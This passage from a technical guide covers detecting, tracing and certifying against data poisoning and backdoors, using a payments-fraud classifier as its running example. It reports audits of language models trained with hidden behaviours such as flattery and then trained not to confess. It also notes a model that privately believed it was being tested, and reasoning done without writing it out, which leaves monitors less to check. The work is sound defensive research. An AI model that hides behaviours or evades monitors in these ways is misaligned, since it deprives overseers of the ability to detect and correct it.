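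Petrowitsch and colleagues used clean controls to show that such lists can mislead. For every backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they searched for the trigger instead of the behaviour, the trigger ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The search had found a phrase that the model learned to notice during fine-tuning, whether or not the phrase changed its answers. They also found that no single method worked against every attempt to hide a backdoor.

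*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that computes a score from the changes in a model's weights and raises an alarm if the score is higher than any clean reference model's. In one test, the original version wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Those two had learned at a quarter of the usual speed, whereas the clean models used to calculate the published false-alarm rate had all been trained with the same settings. After the researchers rescaled each model's changes to a standard size, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run of 50 suspects.

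The correction seems sound, but one of the thresholds is based on a single clean model. A firm wanting to use this detector would have to train several clean models with its normal settings to find out how often it raises a false alarm.

### Auditing language models by questioning

Some hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase and appear only in certain conversations. An auditor can look for them by questioning the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained each version not to admit to its behaviour.

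The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the suspect model and use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes openings for texts, which the suspect continues | 58.0% |
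| A helper model has the suspect write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the suspect's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools get the model being tested to produce many varied texts, which the auditor reads for clues. One such model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. A one-change test would reveal this at once if the auditor changed the user's employer, but the auditor rarely tried that on its own. When it had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

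Tools that read the model's internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the more thorough training against confessing, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points. Sometimes a tool produced the right clue, but the auditor ignored it or followed a false lead. The honesty tool was the most extreme case, as it made the audited models confess to faults they didn't have.

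The study does not give a false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour. An auditor that makes ten guesses about every model will also make ten about a clean one. But the auditor was a small model by current standards, and a stronger one would probably do better.

Further training can also bring out a hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports that fine-tuning only a limited number of parameters brought out hidden behaviours in all seven models that passed its screening, all from the same collection. The screening removed models whose behaviour was weak or rare, so the method may do worse on subtler cases.

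### Translating a model's internal activity into text

Interpretability tools have improved since that study. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of the language model under study. The first copy turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about the originals.

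Auditors with this tool did better than those without it on a benchmark that involved investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The tool also revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. However, the tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so an auditor should use another method to confirm what the descriptions suggest, as the researchers did in their case studies.

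*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less text for ordinary monitors to check. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Since these monitors still need improving and evaluating, defenders probably shouldn't rely on them alone. For now, defenders can best use them to suggest behaviours to test by changing the input.

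### Ordinary models have triggers too

A search may find a trigger that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

Some natural triggers were surprisingly strong. In one model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the result for 90% of the test reviews. In an image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused about 94% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong class. The researchers compared this with a planted patch that covered 4.6%, so a scanner that treats smaller triggers as more suspicious would have ranked the clean model as more suspicious than the tampered one.

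The main cause was the make-up of the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass because most photographs of cows include grass. The defender should fix such a shortcut whatever its origin. The researchers who found the 315 backdoors could remove the kinds they studied by further training, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

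A firm needs evidence from outside the model to find out whether someone planted a trigger. If it still has an earlier approved dataset, it can train a second model on that data and try the trigger on both models. If the trigger works equally well on both, the later changes to the data didn't cause it. If it works only on the current model, someone may have planted it or it may have come from a legitimate batch of new data, so the firm should look for records that contain the trigger and find out who added them.

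### What a dishonest trainer can hide

Better tools won't make these searches complete. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In their setting, the bank hands the training of its loan classifier to an outside company. The company returns a classifier *h̃* and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any loan application *x* and produce a slightly different one, *x*′, for which

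*h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*),

where 1 means that the bank approves the loan and −1 that it refuses. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish *h̃* from a classifier that honest training would have produced.

The proof has two versions, which differ in what the attacker controls. In one, the company controls the finished model and can build in a hidden check based on digital signatures. A bank that can only submit applications and see the answers can't find any application on which the backdoored model differs from the original, unless it can forge a signature. The company can do this to any model without needing the training data.

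In the other version, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers the algorithm uses. The bank may inspect all the weights and training data, but it still can't detect the backdoor. This version covers only two simple kinds of model: those based on random Fourier features, and neural networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them about lattices, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

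Someone who can only edit the payments store has neither kind of control, because the firm trains the model with its own code and random numbers. An editor can influence the model only through the records, and the theorem doesn't establish that records alone can produce an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably fail to meet their strictest standard of undetectability because of the spectral method of Tran and colleagues. They don't prove this, and the spectral method has since failed against several kinds of alteration, so undetectable poisoning has been neither proved possible nor ruled out. A firm that wants a guarantee can train separate models on separate parts of its data, which limits how many models a few altered records can affect.

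Comparing models exposes the payments attack much more easily than the kind of backdoor in the theorem. The payments firm can run two models on its own records and find 400 payments on which they differ. In the theorem's case, a bank would never find an application on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even if it could query both.

The theorem does matter if the person who edits the records also runs the training job, or if the firm pays another company to train the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the client supply the random numbers, or having several servers generate them jointly so that only one server needs to be honest. A simpler option for the payments firm is to have someone outside the training team pick the random seed after the firm has signed the dataset. The seed is the number from which the training program derives all its random choices. The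 firm records it beside the dataset's root, and a second team repeats the training with the same code and seed to check that it produces the same model.

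## Tracing a suspect decision back to training records

Suppose the payments firm tests its model and finds that it lets through a payment confirmed as fraudulent. The firm now needs to know which of its 1,000,000 training records led to that decision. It could retrain the model without each record in turn and note how the payment's fraud score changes, but that would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the result of each run from the model the firm already has.

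### The influence function

Statisticians introduced influence functions in the 1970s, and researchers adapted them to deep learning in 2017, according to Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, define the influence of a training record *z* on an output *f* as

I(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters.

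The last factor, ∇*L*(*z*, θ), is the gradient of the loss on record *z*, which lists how much that loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The Hessian, *H*, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training records curves around the current parameters. Where it curves sharply, the other records limit how far *z* can shift the parameters, so multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, reduces the effect of *z*. The first factor, ∇*f*(θ), lists how much the suspect output would change with a small increase in each parameter.

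A positive influence means that giving the record more weight in training would raise the output, and a negative one means that it would lower it. To estimate the effect of removing the record, reverse the sign and divide by the number of training records. (Some papers define influence with the opposite sign, which is worth checking before deleting anything.)

### A model with one parameter

In the altered store, the narrow pattern has 400 records, of which 50 are labelled "fraud" and 350 "legitimate". Suppose one parameter, θ, sets the fraud probability for this pattern and nothing else:

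*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

Training on the altered labels gives *p* = 0.125. The loss gradient is *p* = 0.125 for a record labelled "legitimate" and *p* − 1 = −0.875 for one labelled "fraud". The Hessian is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.109. If the suspect output is the fraud score, its gradient is also *p*(1 − *p*), so it cancels the Hessian and the influence is the loss gradient with its sign reversed.

| Label | Records | Influence on the fraud score | Estimated change if the firm removes one record | Actual change |
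|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 350 | −0.125 | +0.031 points | +0.031 points |
| Fraud | 50 | +0.875 | −0.219 points | −0.219 points |

The estimates are almost exact for a single record. Every record outside the pattern has an influence of zero in this model, so a list of the records that lower the score would contain 350 payments instead of a million. But all 350 would be tied, because influence measures only a record's effect on the model, and each of the 200 false labels has the same effect as each of the 150 honest ones.

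The estimates are less accurate for groups of records. Adding up the estimates for the 200 false records gives a predicted rise in the score from 12.5% to 18.75%, but removing those records actually raises it to 50/200, or 25%. Each removal makes the remaining records count for more, and the formula does not include this effect.

### Gradients along the training run

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. The theory is also less sound for neural networks, because the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that it rarely does. The formula doesn't apply directly to a random forest, because the forest's output doesn't change smoothly with its parameters.

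A popular substitute, TracIn, follows the training run itself. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, explain the reasoning. One training step on record *z*, with step size η, moves the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*, θ). The loss on a suspect payment *s* therefore falls by approximately

η ∇*L*(*s*, θ)ᵀ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

The software computes this product at several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and adds the results. In the one-parameter model, a missed fraud with its true label has a gradient of −0.875. A record labelled "legitimate" has a gradient of 0.125, so the product is −0.109, and each training step on such a record makes the model worse at recognising the fraud. For a record labelled "fraud", the product is +0.766.

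With language models, short answers tend to have large gradients and can crowd the top of the ranking. A variant called LESS therefore compares only gradient directions, using cosine similarity.

### Comparing representations

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares training examples with the suspect answer using the model's representations instead of its parameters. For each training example, the method records the model's representation at the end of the prompt and computes how that representation would have to change to make the first word of the answer more likely. It joins the two into one vector, builds a vector for the suspect answer in the same way, and ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity of their vectors to that one.

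They tested this by fine-tuning three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on partly poisoned data. In the backdoor test, 250 of 5,000 examples contained a trigger and an answer with altered sentiment. In another test, 100 of 1,000 examples gave the symbol for silver as Na (sodium). The table shows how many of the 100 top-ranked examples were poisoned, with ranges across the three models.

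| Alteration | Share of data poisoned | Best gradient-based method | Representation gradient tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and changed sentiment | 5% | 5–10% | 99.9–100% |
| Harmful answers | 5% | 43–56% | 98–100% |
| Wrong symbol for silver | 10% | 39–53% | 94–98% |

In the backdoor test, the gradient-based methods did little better than picking examples at random. On a 7-billion-parameter model with all parameters fine-tuned, the new method took 26 minutes, compared with 140 hours for LESS. It can also highlight individual words, and in one example it picked out "Na" in the training text.

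These are excellent results, but the task was fairly easy. Each ranking started from a prompt containing the trigger that all the poisoned examples shared. A defender who knew which part of the prompt was the trigger could have found those examples with a text search. All six competing methods were gradient-based, so the study doesn't show how much better the new method is than a text search.

Comparing representations doesn't always work better than comparing gradients. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) tested a method that compares only representations. When asked to find the training examples that stated a given fact, it placed 37.6% of them in the top 50, compared with 49.9% for LESS, which uses gradients. Li and colleagues found that representations and gradients both contributed to their method's results, so the lack of gradients may explain some of the difference. Kachler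 and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate gradient-based rankings. It was 18 to 35 times faster than the best gradient-based alternative, but much less accurate on kinds of data it hadn't been trained on.

### Allowing for chance in training

Influence scores can change from one training run to the next. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. One image had a high influence when it came first and a much lower influence when it came second.

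Their method, f-INE, therefore treats influence as a hypothesis test. At each checkpoint, the software measures how closely the gradient of a random batch of records matches that of the suspect output, once with the record in the batch and once without it. It then asks how well someone could tell the two sets of measurements apart. If a rule wrongly concludes that the record was absent with probability α, and wrongly concludes that it was present with probability β, the influence is

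μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With error rates of 5% and 20%, μ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. If the two sets are indistinguishable, a rule with an α of 5% has a β of 95%, and μ is 0. All the measurements come from a single training run.

To test f-INE on poisoned data, Panda and colleagues added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning set and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on it. They used ten test questions about Biden as the suspect decisions. f-INE placed more than 60% of the slanted examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected from a random ranking. f-INE's scores also varied less between runs. One slanted story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with f-INE but 0.04 with LESS, because LESS averages over checkpoints and the story mattered a great deal at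 only a few of them.

This is a real improvement, but a defender who read the top fifth would still miss up to 20 of the 50 examples. On mislabelled digits, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn.

### Combining influence with other checks

Thota and Nilizadeh's defence for summarising models, mentioned earlier, selects the 20% of training examples with the highest influence, then searches them for summaries that contradict their documents, reverse their sentiment, or add abuse or bias. When 10% of the data was poisoned, the selected examples included between 71% and 86% of the poisoned ones, depending on the model and the type of alteration. The reported recall after the second step is up to 94%. At most 86% of the poisoned examples reached that step, so the 94% can't be a share of all of them and is presumably a share of those that reached it.

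The defence assumes that poisoned examples have unusually high influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisoned examples evenly across high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that appear harmless but do harm. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers collected such answers and ranked 12,000 code examples, half of them insecure, by how closely their gradients matched those of the answers. A random insecure example ranked above a random secure one 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

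They then ranked all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against a collection of unsafe answers. This took about an hour on eight graphics processors, because the software used a small model and computed gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. They removed the highest-ranked 20%, retrained three other models, and measured how often an automated attack got each one to comply with harmful requests.

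| Model | Trained on all the data | After a language model chose 20% to remove | After gradients chose 20% to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient-based removal also beat removing 20% at random. The researchers retrained the models, using three random seeds for each, so this is good evidence that the removed examples mattered as a group, but it is little evidence about any one of them. Nobody is known to have poisoned Tulu 3, and an investigator could hardly check the 188,000 removed examples.

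### When removing the top records changes little

Other researchers have retrained models after removing highly ranked records and found surprisingly small effects. Luo and colleagues studied how readily four language models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour, either deleted the top or bottom 2.5% or doubled its weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were unstable, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and no more reliable than those of changing random examples.

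Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026) reported much the same for seven behaviours of a model fine-tuned on 25,000 examples. For most of them, removing the top 10% of examples was no better than removing a random 10%. For example, only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording that told users their feelings are valid, yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say this any less. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which removal did affect.

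Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these behaviours came from an earlier stage of training and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced many of them. Removing fine-tuning records can't undo what the model learned before it saw them. If a firm builds on somebody else's model, the responsible records may therefore not be in its own store.

Another test used a dataset in which the cause of the misbehavior was known. The dataset combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which makes a model trained on it misbehave more generally, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method chose 6,000 examples to remove.

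| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of internal activity | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Review by a language model | 97% | 0% |

Influence functions removed slightly more of the bad examples than the comparison of internal activity did, but left the model giving twice as many harmful answers. The number of bad records a method finds, which most of the studies above measure, is therefore an imperfect guide to whether removing them will help. The language model did far better here than in the work by Reddy and colleagues, probably because a reader can recognise risky financial advice, whereas the harmful examples in Tulu 3 looked ordinary.

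Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find with a certain property from a model's training text, then retrained the model to confirm that it no longer learned that property. They then checked whether influence functions would have identified those sentences. For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the property. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, compared with 100% for a keyword search. For facts, the best result was 35%. In models trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Someone tracing the claim that antibiotics cure influenza might similarly get a list of pages that mention antibiotics but not influenza.

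Redundancy also makes tracing difficult. If a thousand pages repeat the same false claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a low score. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes this weakness. It validates its method by retraining 270 small models, but adds that influence scores may not predict how large an effect retraining will have.

### Why retraining decides the matter

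An influence score predicts how the suspect decision would change if the firm trained without one record. Retraining without the suspect records measures the actual change, including any effects of removing them together. If the decision stays the same, those records alone didn't cause it, however high they ranked.

The comparison needs controls because retraining alone changes some decisions. The firm should train several models without the suspect records and several without an equal number of randomly chosen records, using the same random seeds for both groups. It should also decide beforehand how large a difference would count as evidence.

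Retraining can't establish that a record is false. In the one-parameter model, removing the 150 genuine "legitimate" records instead of the false ones would raise the fraud score from 12.5% to 20%. The firm needs outside evidence to tell the two groups apart.

Correcting records is a better fix than deleting them. Correcting one false label raises the pattern's score by 0.25 points, eight times as much as deleting the record. Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. When they rewrote the answers in the same examples they had tried deleting, the models' behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction, and more than when they rewrote random examples. But rewriting is a weaker test of cause than deletion. Relabelling the 150 honest payments as fraud would raise the score from 12.5% to 50%, but most of that rise would come from adding false labels, not from removing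 the old ones.

### Unlearning

Retraining a large language model can cost too much to repeat for every suspicion. Unlearning tries to remove the effect of certain records from a finished model. Thota and Nilizadeh use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. At each step, the software changes the parameters to increase the loss on the flagged records *B*:

θ_new = θ_old + α Σ_(*z* ∈ *B*) ∇*L*(*z*, θ_old),

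where α is now the step size. On average, this removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3% of cases, compared with 100% for retraining without the flagged examples. It took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, so the saving was trivial for the smaller models. For the larger ones, unlearning took about eight minutes and retraining several hours.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. On a payment labelled "legitimate", the loss keeps growing as the fraud score approaches 100%, so too many steps would make the model block every payment that fits the pattern. Thota and Nilizadeh limit the process to 50 steps and stop earlier if the quality of ordinary summaries falls too far. An unlearned model also no longer corresponds to any signed version of the dataset. Retraining the payments firm's model takes little compute, so the firm should do that instead of unlearning.

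### The need for a suspect decision

All these methods rank records by their effect on something the defender has already chosen, such as a prompt with a trigger, questions about Joe Biden or a collection of unsafe answers. They therefore need a suspect decision to start from. Thota and Nilizadeh partly avoid this need by averaging influence over 1,000 ordinary documents, which works because their alterations affect summaries in general. But a random sample of 1,000 payments would contain, on average, fewer than one from the narrow pattern.

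Another option is to calculate each record's influence on the model's output for that same record. Mislabelled records often score highly because they disagree with their neighbours. But in the narrow pattern, this would fail in the same way as confident learning, because the 50 surviving fraud records would score 49 times as high as the false ones.

Tracing also can't find records that no longer exist. If someone had deleted 200 fraud records instead of relabelling them, the ranking would list the 150 honest payments that remained, and the firm would find nothing wrong with them.

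### What the payments firm should do

If the firm has a signed version of the training data from before the change, comparing it with the current version is quicker than tracing. Tracing is more useful when a contractor supplied the false labels from the start.

1. Investigators choose, from the verified test set, about ten frauds of the same kind that the model let through. Mixing different kinds of fraud would mix their causes in the ranking.
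2. The firm ranks all the training records by how much each lowers the fraud scores of those ten payments, and averages the rankings over several training runs. In the simple model, the 350 payments labelled "legitimate" come out on top.
3. Investigators compare the top records with the bank's chargeback ledger, then check the case files for those that the ledger doesn't list, which include the 40 frauds that nobody disputed.
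4. The firm retrains without the records it has confirmed as false, and separately without the same number of random records.
5. It corrects the false labels, signs the result as a new version, retrains, and tests the new model on the ten frauds and on the rest of its verified test set.

| Training data | Fraud labels in the pattern | Fraud score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stored | 50 of 400 | 12.5% | Allow |
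| Without 200 random records from the whole store | About 50 of 400 | About 12.5% | Allow |
| Without the 200 false records | 50 of 200 | 25% | Allow |
| With the 200 labels corrected | 250 of 400 | 62.5% | Block |

The firm should compare scores as well as decisions. Removing the false records doubles the fraud score but leaves it below the 50% threshold, so someone who checked only whether the model blocked the payments would wrongly conclude that those records didn't matter. If the score barely changes after the corrections, the firm should look for more false records of the same kind, for deleted records, or for a fault in the code that prepares the data.

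## Showing that a decision does not depend on a few records

The payments firm can trace a bad decision only after it has found one. A certified defence works in advance, providing a proof that changing up to a stated number of training records could not alter a given decision. The proof covers every possible change within that limit, so the firm doesn't have to find the altered records or guess what they look like. In return, the firm usually has to accept a less accurate or more expensive model.

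### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the best-known defence of this kind, DPA. The software hashes each record, divides the hash by *k*, and uses the remainder to assign the record to one of *k* partitions. The firm trains one model on each partition. To judge a new payment, it runs all *k* models and takes the most common answer.

The hash must depend only on the record. If the firm instead assigned records to partitions in turn, in file order, someone who inserted one record at the top would shift all the others into different partitions, changing every model. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged partition always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each partition's records before training and use the partition's number as the random seed.

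Adding or deleting one record changes one partition, and therefore at most one model. At worst, that model moves its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, then *r* such changes leave a gap of at least *n*₁ − *n*₂ − 2*r*. The decision can't change as long as *r* is no more than

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and *t* is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. Levine and Feizi number the possible answers and give every tie to the lower number.

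Suppose the payments firm trains 1,000 models on about 1,000 payments each. It numbers "block" 0 and "allow" 1, and ties go to the lower number, so a tied vote blocks the payment. If 900 models vote to block and 100 to allow, altering 400 models could at most tie the vote, and the firm would still block the payment. If 900 vote to allow and 100 to block, the decision is safe against only 399 altered models, because a tie would change it to "block".

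The firm can use this guarantee without knowing whether its data is clean. If a decision would stay the same after any 400 changes to the current records, and nobody has altered more than 400 records, the original records would have led to the same decision. The firm still has to judge from other evidence how many records someone could have altered.

### Counting a changed record once or twice

If the hash covers the whole payment, including the label, relabelling a payment will usually move it to another partition. One model loses a record and another gains one, so a single change can affect two models. The 900–100 vote to block then tolerates only 200 changed records.

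If the hash covers only the record number, a relabelled payment stays in its partition, so it counts as one change. A second version of Levine and Feizi's defence, which protects only against label changes, assigns records to partitions without using their labels.

An added record always counts as one change, but an attacker can add many records. Diluting the fraud rate in the firm's narrow pattern to 12.5% takes 1,600 extra payments, but 1,000 models can tolerate at most 500 changes.

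### The vote on a rare pattern

With a hash that ignores labels, the 200 relabelled payments can affect at most 200 models, so they could not overturn a vote of 900–100. But the narrow pattern's 400 payments average 0.4 per partition, so about 670 of the 1,000 models would have none in their training data. Those models would classify payments that fit the pattern based on the rest of the merchant category, where 4.4% of payments are fraud, and vote to allow them.

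Suppose, generously, that each of the other models blocks the pattern if more than half of the examples of it in that model's training data are fraud. The table shows the average vote for different numbers of models, all trained on the true labels.

| Models | Payments from the pattern per model | Vote | Decision | Label changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 194 block, 806 allow | Allow (wrong) | 305 |
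| 100 | 4 | 59 block, 41 allow | Block | 9 |
| 10 | 40 | 9 block, 1 allow | Block | 4 |

With 1,000 models, the firm would let the fraud through even if nobody had touched its data, and this wrong decision would have the strongest certificate in the table. A certificate shows only that a decision is stable, so the firm still needs its verified test set to check whether the decision is right.

With 100 or 10 models the decision is right, but it tolerates far fewer than 200 label changes. If a model learns about the pattern only from these records, no other defence could certify the right decision against 200 changes, because relabelling 50 of the 250 frauds lowers the pattern's fraud rate to 50%. At that rate, even a single model trained on all the data stops blocking the pattern.

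Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the best learning method needs *n* clean records to get a decision right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* altered records in a training set of *N*. They proved this for several idealised tasks. In one, there are *m* equally common kinds of input with unrelated labels, so a model can only memorise the answer for each kind. The model needs about *m* random records to see an example of a given kind, and an attacker can change the decision for that kind by altering about one record in *m*.

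The payments pattern resembles this task. It makes up one payment in 2,500, so the rule gives a limit of roughly 1,000,000/2,500 = 400, which is the number of records in the pattern. A model needs fewer records to learn common payments and payments that resemble many others, so its decisions on them can withstand more alterations.

By the same rule, a method that learns from fewer examples should also give stronger certificates. Wang and colleagues changed only how they varied the training images, which doubled DPA's certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on a traffic-sign dataset without reducing accuracy.

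### The first results

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the models classify correctly and for which the vote tolerates a given number of changes. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's original results. The last column shows the number of changes at which certified accuracy was 50%.

| Images | Permitted changes | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Changes tolerated for half of the test images |
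|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Additions and deletions | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | Labels only | 3,000 | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Additions and deletions | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Additions and deletions | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Additions and deletions | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | Labels only | 400 | 95.80% | 176 |

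On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 weakened the typical certificate. More models allow a larger vote gap in principle, but each of the 250 was trained on only 200 images and was right 35% of the time, so their votes were scattered.

The label-only results are much better because every model could first learn from all the images without their labels, and then needed only a few labels. This approach assumes that nobody has altered the images, so it suits a firm worried about a labelling contractor but not one worried about an intruder who can edit whole records.

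In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi classified the digits 1 and 7 with 95.5% accuracy and certified that every correct answer would stay the same even if 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels were changed. The images fall into two natural clusters, so the labels are needed only to identify which digit each cluster represents. The payments firm couldn't use this method because the frauds and honest payments in its narrow pattern look alike.

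### Fewer models, examined more closely

Several later methods kept the vote but improved on DPA. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes two of them. Finite Aggregation gives the models overlapping sets of data in a structured way, and Run-off Election adds a second round of voting. Both have larger proven tolerances than DPA.

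A more recent approach relaxes DPA's most pessimistic assumption, that one altered record is enough to switch a model's vote. Suppose ten models have each seen 25 frauds and 15 legitimate payments from the narrow pattern, and all ten vote to block. DPA certifies this decision against only five label changes. But someone would have to relabel five frauds to lower one model's fraud share to 50% and switch its vote, and six models must switch before the overall decision changes. That takes 30 label changes, so the decision tolerates 29. A single model trained on all 400 payments would tolerate 49.

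*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into an efficient method. For each model in an ensemble, the method calculates how many label changes it would take to move that model's vote to each other answer. It then finds the combination with the fewest changes that alters the ensemble's result. On CIFAR-10, ten models tolerated a median of 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same type. On handwritten digits, 12 models tolerated 356 changes, while 1,200 tolerated 82.

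The 219 is lower than the 392 in the table above, and the 392 came from a different type of model, so the result is mainly evidence that heavy partitioning isn't always necessary. With no partitioning, the method could certify some CIFAR-10 images against 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the data, whereas Levine and Feizi's method could certify none beyond 500. The calculation covers only label changes, and it is exact for infinitely wide neural networks but approximate for real ones.

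Heavy partitioning is especially harmful when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the labels of a citation network with seven classes among 80 models. The vote was right only about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for one model trained on all the labels. They then let each model label more of the data with its own confident predictions and train on those labels too. This improved both accuracy and certificates in their tests, but it would be risky for a rare kind of fraud, because a model trained without examples of that fraud would confidently label the fraudulent payments as legitimate.

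### When the attacker also changes the input

DPA's guarantee compares decisions on the same input. A backdoor's trigger changes the input too, which might mislead some of the models by itself.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, cover both changes in one certificate. They train each model on a small random sample of the records and add random noise to the training images and the input. Most samples contain few altered records, and the noise hides small alterations. For images of the digits 1 and 7, certified accuracy was above 45% when 2% of the training images were altered. An earlier method that added noise without sampling gave no useful certificate when more than 0.5% were altered.

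The guarantee holds only if each image has changed by no more than a set amount, and it doesn't cover added or deleted records. It required 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Adding noise to the labels as well helped only on tasks with two classes.

Another method, differential privacy, limits how much any one record can affect training and then adds noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines either this kind of training or DPA with noise on the input. Certifying the private version also requires training many models, and the noise can reduce accuracy.

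### Computing costs

Training many models does not have to take longer than training one, because each is trained on less data and can be smaller. Wang and Feizi tested this on 1.28 million small images. A single model took 5.3 hours to train, and 16 narrower models took 2.9 hours in total. However, the 16 models took 78 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 14 seconds for the single model.

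The payments firm could afford 1,000 small models, but they would fail to learn some rare fraud patterns, and the fraud they missed would cost the firm more than the models themselves.

### Certificates for language models

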